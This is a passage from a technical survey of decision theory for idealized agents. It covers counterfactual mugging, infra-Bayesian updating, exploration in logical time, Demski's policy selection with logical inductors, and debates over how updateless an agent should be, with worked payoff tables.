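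Replacing random exploration with another source of uncertainty would not help either. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack in one-shot problems and suggested that agents rely on the uncertainty they naturally have before they finish thinking. But an agent that conditioned on heads would still expect to lose $10 by paying.

### The infra-Bayesian reply

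The strongest reply from learning theory is that an agent can learn to pay if its hypotheses connect what it does after heads with what it gets after tails. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed such a theory, called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a definite probability to everything the agent might see. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in its simplest form, a convex set of probability distributions, one that contains every mixture of its members. Such a hypothesis can describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy says this is useful when the world contains a predictor, because an agent cannot fully model something that is predicting it.

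An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent called Murphy picked the least favourable possibility that the hypothesis allows. For counterfactual mugging, Kosoy replaces Omega's prediction with a guess that Murphy makes before the toss and the agent cannot see. If the coin lands heads and the agent's response shows that the guess was wrong, the agent receives an enormous reward. Kosoy's detailed example uses a finite bonus, which corresponds to $200 with a prize of $100 and a payment of $10. The average payoffs are then

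| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | $95 | $45 |
| Refuse | $150 | $0 | $0 |

Murphy does best by guessing correctly, so the agent can guarantee itself $45 by paying but nothing by refusing. The agent never receives the bonus, which is there to make it reason as if its policy controlled the guess.

The agent still pays after it has seen heads, because an infra-Bayesian update does not simply discard the tails branch. It adds to each possibility a number for the utility at stake in the branches that the observation has ruled out. If Murphy guessed "pays", the tails branch contributes 0.5 × $100 = $50, and if Murphy guessed "refuses", it contributes nothing. After heads, the agent therefore compares

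```
pay:      $50 + 0.5 × (−$10)  =  $45
refuse:   $0  + 0.5 × $0      =   $0
```

Kosoy and Appel prove in general that the updated agent ranks its remaining options as it did before the observation. Kosoy tells Filan that the obvious alternative, updating every distribution in the set separately, lacks this property. That method would discard the $50, which the exploring agent's records also omit.

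The proofs rely on several conditions. In the simplest version, the agent cannot randomize in ways Omega doesn't predict. Kosoy has outlined an extension in which Omega predicts the agent's probabilities, but the extension needs statistical tests to check whether those predictions are accurate.

The problem must also be "pseudocausal", meaning that the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Otherwise the agent might be unable to disprove a wrong guess about its behavior. Counterfactual mugging qualifies because the coin lands heads half the time. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor does not, since Murphy could leave the large box empty on the guess that the agent would take both boxes, and the agent would never get to show that it would have one-boxed. A small chance that Omega fills the box by mistake fixes this.

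In 2025, Kosoy presented a version of the theory without the enormous reward and proved that it recommends the same policy as functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, when a pseudocausal problem is repeated enough times. Counterfactual mugging is one of Kosoy's examples. Problems that nearly violate the pseudocausal condition need more repetitions, as counterfactual mugging would if heads were extremely rare.

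These results show what the agent does once it has the right hypothesis, which it can learn only if its prior includes it. Kosoy's general guarantee is that if the environment has one of the properties in the agent's prior, the agent's average payoff will eventually be at least as high as that property lets it guarantee. This holds in the limit where the agent cares almost as much about distant rounds as about the present one. The agent must also be able to learn its hypotheses without falling into a trap, a mistake from which it could never recover.

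This is compatible with the exploring agent's records. An infra-Bayesian agent that pays for many rounds receives about $45 a round, as its hypothesis predicted, and if it refuses for many rounds, the prizes stop. It learns from its average payoff under a sustained policy, and never observes a profit from paying in a round when the coin landed heads. The guarantee doesn't help with a single mugging that the agent first hears about after the toss. In that case, whether the agent pays depends on its prior.

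Some readers objected that giving the agent a huge reward for proving Omega wrong changes the problem, since Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens when the predictor errs. Kosoy replied that the agent should be judged by what it earns, and that in repeated problems it earns as much as UDT would. This seems a fair defence of the agent's behaviour, but the agent gets the connection between paying and the prize from the hypothesis and would not have discovered it by comparing its payoffs after heads.

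Kosoy had earlier doubted that such an agent could learn to pay, because it was unclear how anyone could learn from observation that Omega responds to a situation that did not occur. Kosoy proposed at the time that the agent make visible commitments before the toss, so that it could compare the results of committing to pay and committing to refuse. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough and be stuck with them forever, and Kosoy answered that the commitments would have to expire after a finite time. Kosoy was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to handle counterfactual mugging, but thought that an agent that expected to face it might want to create a successor that could make commitments.

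## Exploring at an earlier stage of reasoning, or in logical time

If Omega uses a logical coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd, the agent has no time before the toss at which to commit itself, because the digit has always been odd or always been even. The nearest substitute is a stage of the agent's reasoning at which it has not yet worked out the digit. Several proposals move both the agent's choice and its exploration to such a stage.

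### What comes earlier in logical time

Logical time is an informal ordering of computations. One computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result or can take account of it. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the game mentally, loses within a few moves, and so leaves the bishop where it is. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on the imagined game's result.

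The order of events in logical time can differ from their order in clock time. Demski's second example is the hitchhiker stranded in the desert, where the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions. Ekman reads the hitchhiker's face to decide whether a promise to pay is sincere. In clock time, Ekman judges first and the hitchhiker later decides whether to pay. But Ekman knows from experience how people's faces relate to what they do, and the hitchhiker's mind works much like other people's. The general connection between faces and behaviour comes earlier in logical time than either Ekman's judgement or the hitchhiker's decision.

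A commenter recalled the example that motivated the term "logical time". Ekman has caught the hitchhiker lying, and the hitchhiker wants a second chance. The hitchhiker has to show that they have since learned what happens to people who don't pay, and that further thinking during the drive won't change their mind again. Repeating the promise more convincingly won't help, because they were lying a moment ago. The commenter wondered when two agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time.

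An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be logically later than it, so two agents that try to predict each other compete to be last. But being earlier is sometimes better. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver will predictably go straight, the other's best option is to swerve.

Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want a formal definition. One rough model is a theorem prover that works from short proofs to long ones, where a fact's logical time is when the prover finds its proof. A predictor with stronger axioms can find shorter proofs, so it is early in proof length but late in logical strength. Logical inductors merge the two dimensions, because with more computing time they learn to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An inductor that has run only briefly can also forecast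 an agent that computes for much longer, if the agent has settled into a reliable pattern. These forecasts can be wrong, because only running the whole computation guarantees the right answer.

### Learning from smaller agents that explored

In one sense, agents that use a logical inductor already explore in logical time. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the evidence from exploration as data on what happened when "simpler versions of yourself randomly explored". The agent on day n can be a larger agent facing its own instance of the problem, rather than the same agent from day n − 1 a day later, and it can treat the smaller agents' results as mathematical facts.

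A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a post that criticizes exploration rules, illustrates this with an agent whose brain has size 10^1000. This agent can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the 5-and-10 problem and see how the smaller agent's action relates to its payoff. Exploration can therefore inform a decision that the larger agent will make only once.

The explorers bear the cost of exploration. Suppose 10,000 agents of increasing size each face the 5-and-10 problem once, and each takes the $5 note by exploring with probability 1 percent. About 100 of them lose $5 each. The largest agent can learn from all the smaller explorers without losing any money, but its own 1 percent chance of exploring costs it 5 cents on average. An agent that explores learns nothing that it can still use, and only larger agents benefit. Yet each agent in this setting cares only about its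 own payoff. The commenter notes that with a more dangerous action, any particular agent might do itself irrecoverable harm by exploring, although few would.

This doesn't make any agent explore less, as a reply in the same discussion points out. Under the standard rule, agents explore forever, and ε does not depend on how much evidence smaller agents have already supplied, so the 10,000th agent explores as often as the tenth. If every agent above a certain size stopped exploring, a trader with enough money could again distort the expected utility of the untaken action without risking a loss.

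Learning from smaller agents also leaves Newcomb's problem unsolved. If each smaller agent faces an Omega of about its own size, that Omega doesn't foresee the agent's explorations either. The larger agent then learns from a long record in which taking both boxes paid more.

### Exploring where predictors can see it

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) tries to change what an agent learns from exploring. Ordinary exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but many payoffs depend on what it does predictably. A direct remedy is to explore in a way that others can foresee.

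In one version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and leaving the transparent box behind costs 1. Suppose a habitual two-boxer takes one box every hundredth day, and Omega knows the schedule. On those days Omega fills the box and the agent gets 9. On other days the box is empty and the agent gets 0, so the agent's records show a higher payoff from one-boxing.

The first problem is that traders in the agent's own market also have access to the schedule, so a wealthy trader can stay out of the market on the scheduled days and distort the value of one-boxing on the other days. The agent has good records from the scheduled days, but its market need not use them on the others.

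The second problem appears in games. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the opponent foresees that the agent will explore by cooperating. The opponent can defect and get 5, leaving the agent with 0. A predictable defection gets the agent 1, so it learns to defect. An agent also can't learn to mix its moves from predictable actions. In rock-paper-scissors, each move loses if the opponent predicts it, so the agent records three losing moves and can't tell from them that mixing evenly would break even.

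A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* describes ordinary exploration as cutting every link between the agent and whatever might predict it. The agent then treats anything that still varies with its action as something it causes. Some of those links are useful, such as a partner's ability to work out that the agent will cooperate, and others are harmful, such as Death's ability to predict which city the traveller will choose. The commenter proposes that the agent predictably choose a policy that keeps the useful links and cuts the harmful ones, even if the policy's actions are hard to predict.

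### NicerBot, and an opponent that teaches

Demski addresses the second problem by exploring over policies instead of actions. A policy could be any function from everything the agent has deduced to an action, but there are far too many such functions for a logical inductor to consider. For a game where both players move at once, Demski suggests a smaller class of policies that turn the agent's prediction of the other player into a probability for the agent's own action.

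One such policy is NicerBot. If it expects the other player to cooperate with probability q, it cooperates with probability q + δ, up to a maximum of 1, where δ is a small margin. If δ is 1 percent and NicerBot's estimate of q is accurate, the other player can expect these payoffs:

```
always defect            (q = 0):       1 + 4δ  =  1.04
cooperate 99% of the time (q = 1 − δ):  3 + 2δ  =  3.02
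always cooperate         (q = 1):       3
```

The other player's best reply is to cooperate 99 percent of the time. NicerBot then always cooperates and averages 2.97, so it gives up a little to get an opponent that mostly cooperates.

When two NicerBots meet, whichever one updates its estimate of the other uses the margin to raise its own probability of cooperating above the other's, and this repeats until both always cooperate. Without the margin, each would just copy its estimate of the other, and they could stay at any shared probability, including zero.

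An agent that explores NicerBot predictably might therefore find that other players respond by cooperating, and so adopt NicerBot. But LIEDT and LICDT would defect, because they take as given both their own predicted probability of cooperating and NicerBot's response to it. Demski suggests this may be acceptable if the aim is to cooperate only with players who understand the game better.

Those players pose a different danger. A shrewd opponent can defect whenever the agent tries NicerBot and hold out for "NicerBot++", which cooperates with a much higher probability than its opponent does. To put numbers on this, suppose NicerBot++ adds 40 percentage points instead of one. The opponent always defects against NicerBot and cooperates 60 percent of the time with NicerBot++:

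| Policy the agent tries | Agent's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| NicerBot | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| NicerBot++ | 1.80 | 3.80 |

The agent learns to use NicerBot++. The opponent loses almost 2 a round while it refuses to cooperate with NicerBot, but afterwards it gets 3.80 a round instead of the 3.02 it could have had from the start. The opponent achieves this by choosing its moves to influence what the agent learns, while the agent adopts whatever has scored best.

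A commenter replied that NicerBots are not exploitable in any strong sense, even when perfectly predictable, because they won't cooperate with a defector. That is true of NicerBot with a small margin. But the opponent in this example exploits the learning process that chooses between policies, and a patient opponent could do the same to any agent whose exploration of policies it can observe.

### Choosing a policy with an earlier market

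To solve the first problem, Demski has an earlier state of the agent's market control exploration. Let m be a stage far below n. The agent on day n explores when this sentence is true:

```
S_n is true exactly when P_m(S_n) < ε
```

The market that chooses the action at stage m can't predict whether its own price is above or below ε, so exploration remains uncertain at that stage and the market can still condition on every option. But any predictor that has run the same inductor beyond stage m can look up the price and know whether the agent will explore.

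If the agent acted on the earlier market's beliefs, it would become easier to predict but less intelligent. Demski therefore combines the two repairs. The agent uses a briefly run market to choose a policy, which determines how it uses the beliefs of a market that has run for much longer.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turns this into an algorithm. Here 𝒫_n is a finite set of policies, each of them a program that takes a market state and returns an action:

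```
m         =  f(n),  with f(n) far below n

best_n    =  the p in 𝒫_n that maximizes
             E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

policy_n  =  a random member of 𝒫_n   if exploration_n
             best_n                   otherwise

A(n)      =  policy_n( P_n )
```

The first line sets the stage at which the agent chooses its policy. For example, f(n) could be the base-2 logarithm of n, in which case an agent that can run its market to stage 1,048,576 would choose at stage 20.

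The second step compares policies by their conditional expected utilities in the early market. It refers to an unspecified problem x because n may be so large that the early market isn't yet trading sentences about it. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, every x from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has f(x) = 20, so the agent is asking how well a policy does across about a million problems. Little should be lost by this, because the chosen policy can later look up facts about the true n. (Demski assumes an inductor that withstands traders with exponential running time, instead of the usual polynomial time, so that the early market has sensible beliefs about sentences of the required length.)

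Exploration happens in the third step, where a random policy occasionally replaces the early market's highest-ranked one. Both the decision to explore and the choice of random policy are pseudorandom relative to stage m. In the last step, the agent runs its market to stage n and feeds the result to the policy, without reconsidering the policy itself.

The set of policies has to grow with n, or it might never include the best one. If it grows too quickly, the policy with the highest estimate may rank first because of an error, even though the estimate for any given policy eventually becomes accurate. Slower growth lets traders correct this. If the winning policies turn out to be worth less than their estimates by some regular amount, a trader can bet against all the estimates near the top. Demski thinks some rate of growth is slow enough for such a trader to correct the errors, but did not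 work out which.

One available policy is to act like LIDT and take the action with the highest expected utility in the later market. Another is to be NicerBot. The early market can therefore leave most of the reasoning to the later market and still determine how to use the later market's results.

This resembles UDT 2, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent represents policies as programs and decides how long to think before picking one. Paul Christiano asked whether policy selection got any problem right that UDT 2 got wrong, and Demski didn't think it did. The advantages Demski saw were that policy selection is precisely defined and that f sets how updateless the agent is. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) adds that fixing the time of choice matters less than it seems, since the early market can pick a policy of thinking longer before settling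 on a strategy.

### What the algorithm does in each problem

Demski claims the following results about what the agent converges to as n grows. Convergence is slow when f grows slowly. Demski argues for the first four results informally, without full proofs, and offers the last only as a plausible guess.

| Problem | What the agent converges to | Condition | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10 | Taking the $10 | It keeps exploring policies | Informal argument |
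| Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin | Paying | The market at stage f(n) can't yet compute the coin | Informal argument |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | One-boxing | f(n) is far enough below the predictor's stage | Informal argument |
| XOR blackmail | Refusing | It chooses its policy before learning whether a letter has come | Informal argument |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Possibly something near NicerBot | Unclear | Conjecture |

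The usual argument applies to the 5-and-10 problem. Exploration sometimes selects the policy of taking the $10, so the market can't keep rating that policy as bad.

Suppose the coin for each problem x in counterfactual mugging is a different distant digit of pi. The early market assigns each result a probability of one half. With a payment of $10 and a prize of $100, it values a policy of paying at $45 and one of refusing at $0. Exploring the policy of paying confirms this, because the early market averages over problems with both results. The later market may be certain that the coin landed heads, but by then the agent is following a policy that pays anyway. If the early market could compute that digit, it would value paying at a loss of $10, and the agent would refuse.

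Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that this works in a special case, but that information doesn't divide neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore. Choosing a policy settles how the agent should react to each piece of information, whether by using it or ignoring it.

#### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but can compute for longer than the predictor. It can work out exactly what the predictor did, so the content of the opaque box looks like a settled fact. Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) states the payoff for a predictor that is one stage behind the agent:

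```
U_n  =  $1,000,000 × P_(n−1)(one-box)  +  $1,000 if the agent two-boxes
```

An agent that reliably one-boxes gets $1,000,000. If it explores by two-boxing at stage n, the predictor fails to predict this, and the agent records about $1,001,000. It then learns to two-box and gets little more than $1,000. The agent's greater computing power has only helped it see that the box's content is already fixed.

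Policy selection places the agent's choice before the prediction. Suppose the predictor runs the inductor to stage g(n), where g(n) lies between f(n) and n. If g(n) is the square root of n, the order for n = 1,048,576 is

```
stage 20:           the agent chooses or explores a policy
stage 1,024:        the predictor fills the box
stage 1,048,576:    the policy chooses the action
```

The predictor can reproduce the calculation at stage 20, including any exploration. If the agent explores a policy of two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If it explores a policy of one-boxing, it gets $1 million. It would get the same payoffs by following either policy reliably, so it learns to one-box.

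The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the amount is proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the agent does best by one-boxing every time. If the predictor puts in the full $1 million whenever that probability is at least 95 percent, the agent can one-box 96 percent of the time and take both boxes otherwise, for an average of $1,000,040.

Agents that search for proofs can't use the same trick. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that reasons with stronger axioms than the agent but has less time. An agent that stopped thinking early could see that one-boxing has a short proof, which the predictor would find, and so collect the million. But the agent would have trouble knowing when to stop. It would have to prove that it was still early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, yet already have checked that the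 predictor's conclusions were sound. Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own reliability, makes it very unlikely that any one proof length allows both. A logical inductor is more likely to have a point at which it can do both, because it can learn to trust a stronger system without proving it sound.

Demski applies the same reasoning to an agent whose existence depends on a prediction. Its creator wants flowers and runs the agent's program only if the program will predictably plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but less than never existing would. An agent that already knows it exists considers only the loss from planting. Policy selection favours planting if the early market hasn't yet determined whether the creator ran the program, and if the utility function covers the worlds in which the creator didn't. This solution fails if the market starts with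 the agent's sense data or axioms about the agent, because these can reveal that the agent exists before policy selection.

A rival theory one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor without exploring. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent with a finite list of models, each a function from a strategy to a payoff. The agent drops models that mispredict its payoffs, picks the remaining model with the highest possible payoff, and follows the strategy that earns that payoff in the model. Because it puts strategies such as "always one-box" into the model, it never has to condition on an action it won't take. But this agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and choosing the most optimistic model fails when the list is infinite. The agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because some remaining model always predicts that the next press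 will start an endless run of rewards.

#### Blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma

XOR blackmail takes more care to set up, because the blackmailer must know how the agent would respond to a letter before deciding whether to send one. Demski adds a simulated agent whose market receives the letter in every case. The blackmailer observes the simulated agent's response and whether the disaster will occur, then decides whether to send the real letter. The early market estimates that no policy changes the chance of disaster and that a policy of paying only costs money. The agent therefore refuses, whereas LIEDT pays because, once a letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no disaster.

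Demski is much less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. Two NicerBots are not in equilibrium, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. The players' behaviour might still hover near NicerBot. Demski expects the outcomes to resemble correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through shared signals and none gains by ignoring them. Demski also expects the outcomes to change dramatically if the players use different functions f.

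*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation would have to come from policies that respond to one another. In Demski's account of logical time, a player can treat games between versions of both players who have had less time to think as earlier rounds of the same game. It could then play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other player cooperated in the earlier games, even though the real game happens only once. LIDT agents also learn from such games, but they don't use this opportunity because each considers only the payoff from its current decision.

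Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it depends on choosing f well and gives little insight into how to do that. Demski was also fairly sure that it fails on Troll Bridge, where a troll punishes exploration itself. Still, Demski knew of no other trick that cleanly solved as many problems at once.

### What the later market knows

Stiennon, whose agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, raised a further objection to exploring at an early stage. Predictors can use the early price that controls exploration, but the agent's own later market can look it up too. On an ordinary day, that price shows that the agent is not exploring. If the market can also predict the agent's usual choice, it gives every other action a probability close to zero, and its conditional expectations for those actions can again take any value.

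*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tries to avoid this by borrowing the missing values from the early stage. Let k be a stage far below n, and let δ now be a small probability:

```
explore is true exactly when P_k(explore) < ε

if explore:   choose an action pseudorandomly at stage k
otherwise:    take the action a with the highest value, which is
                  E_n( U | A = a )               if P_n(A = a) is at least δ
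                  E_k( U | A = a and explore )   if P_n(A = a) is below δ
```

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a habitual one-boxer estimates the value of one-boxing from the later market, which gives about $1,000,000. It estimates the value of two-boxing from stage k. The predictor foresees explorations that begin at stage k, so the estimate for two-boxing is about $1,000, and the agent keeps one-boxing.

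The borrowed value ignores everything the agent has learned since stage k. Stiennon shows how this can go wrong by adding a logical coin that neither stage k nor the predictor can compute, but stage n can. Two-boxing earns an extra $1,000,000 if the coin lands heads. The agent should then two-box on heads and one-box on tails, which would average $1,000,500. The predictor, which doesn't know the coin, would give one-boxing a probability of one half and put $500,000 in the box. But when the agent knows the coin has landed tails, it compares

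```
one-boxing, valued at stage n:    $500,000
two-boxing, valued at stage k:    $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000  =  $501,000
```

Two-boxing looks better because heads still has a probability of one half at stage k. The agent would therefore two-box on tails as well, so it can't consistently follow the best policy.

Stiennon's fix combines the agent's ignorance at stage k of whether it is exploring with its knowledge at stage n of the coin. The agent takes its stage-k expected payoff for each result of the coin and weights these payoffs by its stage-n probabilities. On tails, two-boxing is then worth $1,000, and the agent correctly takes one box. For facts that depend on the agent's action, Stiennon needed a more elaborate construction, which extracts the part of the agent's knowledge that carries no information about the action. Stiennon later added a warning that the post has major flaws. The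 theorem and examples don't work with the construction as stated, and much depends on which facts the agent starts with.

Policy selection avoids some of this trouble because the agent uses the early market to compare whole policies, and that market's uncertainty keeps the comparisons well defined. The trouble returns if the chosen policy relies on the later market's conditional expectations. Suppose a logical coin decides which of two envelopes holds $10 and which holds $5, and only the later market can compute it. Always taking the same envelope averages $7.50. A policy of taking whichever envelope has the higher conditional expected value at stage n should earn $10. But once the later market can predict the agent's choice, a wealthy trader can make the other envelope look worthless without risking any money. At best, the early market would value this policy low enough that the agent would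 choose another.

An agent that already knew how the coin determines the contents could use a policy that depends only on the coin's price. If it instead had to learn this connection by trying the envelopes, it would need a second exploration clause at stage n, and a predictor at an earlier stage could not foresee when that clause would apply.

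## How early to choose a policy, and doubts that exploration can be updateless

Exploration can correct an agent's beliefs about its options only if the agent updates on the results. But to pay in counterfactual mugging, an agent has to choose its policy without using what it knows about the coin. To do both, an agent must learn from some results and ignore others. In policy selection, the function f determines which results the agent uses, because the market that chooses the policy has run only to stage f(n).

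Demski wants the choice to come after the market's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns what the agent should ignore, and offers no method for finding that point. As a worked illustration, suppose the market needs 50 stages to form sensible estimates of what each policy earns, and can compute a certain logical coin from stage 100 onwards. The agent then chooses well while f(n) is at least 50 and below 100:

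| f(n) | Values of n at which the agent chooses well |
|---|---|
| square root of n | 2,500 to 9,999 |
| base-2 logarithm of n | about 10^15 to 10^30 |

With the logarithm, the agent stays ignorant of the coin for far longer, but it acts on poor beliefs until n is enormous. If the market could compute the coin by stage 40, no choice of f would work, because the market would never be both sensible and ignorant of the coin. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. To pay even when the coin is fairly easy to compute, an agent has to choose its policy while it still takes crazier possibilities seriously.

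Demski and colleagues call these early beliefs, the agent's "prior", terrible, because a logical inductor that has barely run can believe almost anything. Suppose an early market assigns 95 percent probability to the coin having landed on the side where Omega asks for $10. The expected value of a policy of paying is then 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10, a loss of $4.50, so the agent refuses. More exploration could correct this estimate, but only by giving the market more results to learn from, which means running it to a later stage.

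### Adding more stages

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* whether a still earlier market could decide how to use the early one. If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, and n is 1,048,576, the order would be

```
stage 4:            decide how stage 20 should choose a policy
stage 20:           choose a policy
stage 1,048,576:    the policy chooses the action
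```

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on an updateless theory for logical inductors, replied that they had tried something similar and that it can help in particular cases. Each added stage protects more against learning the wrong thing too soon. But the first decision is now made by a market that has run for only four stages, whose decisions are likely to be sillier, and someone still has to choose how fast f should grow.

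Soto thinks there is no general answer to how early an agent should choose its policy. A market can be stopped too early, before it has updated on enough, or too late, after it has updated on information it should have ignored. To stop at the right point, the agent would already have to know which information it wanted to use. It could work that out by thinking at length, but by then it would have learned everything. Otherwise, it would have to happen to start with the right prior.

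Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is updateless about too much might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, because it still gives weight to worlds in which they do, while one that is updateless about too little might miss the gains from cooperating with similar reasoners it can never contact. Soto agreed that the right things to study were the human prior and our actual surroundings, rather than a rule that works for every prior.

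### What an updateless agent fails to learn

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason not to rely on a fixed prior. Agents need broad priors in order to learn, and a broad prior includes strange worlds. In one of them, lizards reward agents whose policy is to behave updatefully on Earth. Demski gives this world a prior probability of 50 percent, but a small probability has the same effect if the reward is large. At 1 in 1,000, paying Omega is worth 0.999 × $45 and refusing is worth 0.001 times the lizards' reward. An updateless agent therefore refuses Omega once the reward exceeds about $45,000, even after a century on Earth without seeing a lizard.

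A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too, since one might never eat an apple in case a god rewards abstainers after death. Demski replied that evidence can at least lower an updateful agent's probability for such a god, while an updateless agent keeps using its prior. Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite incentive would cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski admitted overstating how often strange worlds would prevent learning, but doubted that everything would cancel.

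In Demski's second example, a mugging repeats every week based on a single coin toss. Omega asks for $100 each time and, had the coin landed the other way, would have given the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid. An updateless agent pays forever, because under its prior each later week's bargain is as good as the first. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

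LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an attempt at a middle course, in which the agent allows some changes in the probabilities it uses to judge policies without fully updating on its evidence. One version that Demski considers, without endorsing it as a requirement of rationality, applies UDT with beliefs that update on the evidence after a delay. If the delay is 50 weeks, the agent makes 50 payments on a single toss and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its beliefs don't yet include that week's result. The length of the delay is a free choice, much like f.

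Demski also sketches a way to limit the payments by treating the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask five times. In Nash bargaining, a standard model of how two parties divide gains, they choose the outcome that maximizes the product of what each receives beyond what it would get without a deal. If that fallback is $0 for both, the figures are

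| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it has to pay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best bargain is to pay twice. Demski calls this hand-waving, and an obvious gap is that the side that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain.

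Soto told Demski that an agent must choose between updating, which risks harm from what it learns, and refusing to update, which leaves it stuck with its prior. Demski answered that across repeated problems an agent can get some of the benefits of both by paying sometimes. Soto replied that each individual decision still forces the choice. Both seem right, and they disagree mostly about how much a good compromise is worth. Demski expects theory to help find one, while Soto expects more from messier work on which kinds of learning are safe for humans in particular.

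#### When the prior already leaves room for learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a case in which people have narrowed the right prior for an AI to two candidates, and only the AI could find out which is correct. They would want it to update on the answer. A commenter replied that an ordinary updateless agent would do so anyway. If one envelope holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which, the agent's best policy is to run the computation and open the one with $100.

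Demski agreed that this works for some priors and used a second case to show where it fails. An AI is equally unsure whether puppies or rainbows are what matters. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and evidence will show the AI which hypothesis is true. The expected values depend on whether each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true or about both worlds equally:

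| Policy | Cares about its own world | Cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless agent follows the evidence. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters, because under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows have value in the puppy world too. Similarly, an updateless agent can plan to explore by trying each option and acting on what it finds, but whether it makes that plan depends on beliefs it held before trying anything.

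### Learning as a bargaining risk

Soto argues more broadly that updatelessness is a poor general solution, because the trade-off between learning and commitment arises with every piece of information. If an agent might face a counterfactual mugging on the trillionth digit of pi, it has a reason not to let its actions depend on that digit. But it also has a reason to learn the digit, which it might need elsewhere. If the only other use were answering a quiz question, the agent could plan to compute the digit for the quiz and then forget it. In practice, agents can rarely foresee all the uses of a fact, or even which facts they might learn.

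Muggings by Omega are rare, but Soto argues that bargaining regularly creates equivalent situations. For example, suppose two drivers play chicken. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then picks the best response never crashes, but an opponent who knows this will go straight and leave the waiting driver with −1. If a driver is instead 90 percent sure that the other would yield to a firm commitment to go straight, committing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better than −1. But if both drivers reason this way, both commit and both get −10.

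This is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit before it learns anything that would make it back down. Even thinking about what the other driver is likely to do can count as learning, so a driver may decide to stop thinking early. That is a problem for exploration in logical time, which consists of working out how the game would go and using the result. Soto puts the chance that most superintelligences would adopt the same degree of updatelessness below 50 percent, and also puts the chance that they could easily avoid such races below 50 percent.

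Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory preceded UDT, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. Learning more doesn't break its commitments, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that talk of fear had been a simplification. The agent still has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's point therefore answers the objection that updatelessness requires ignorance, but it doesn't determine which prior an agent should have.

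Another commenter suggested discouraging early commitments by having a driver who finds that the other has committed to going straight also go straight, just often enough to make the commitment unprofitable. With the payoffs above, the probability must be more than 1 in 11 for the committed driver to average less than the 0 that both would get by swerving. Soto doubted that this would solve the problem, because the other side might have its own idea of a fair outcome and punish anyone who departed from it.

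In a separate exchange, a commenter told Soto that the issue was the order in which an agent computes things. An agent may already know a fact, choose its policy without using that fact, and then immediately apply the policy to it. This describes policy selection well, and Soto likes a version where the early reasoner also learns, but slowly. The later reasoner follows the early one's policy for a long time, until the early one changes its mind. Soto suspects that any problem this can't solve has no solution, so the remaining choice is how fast the early reasoner should learn.

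### Updating on computations but not on observations

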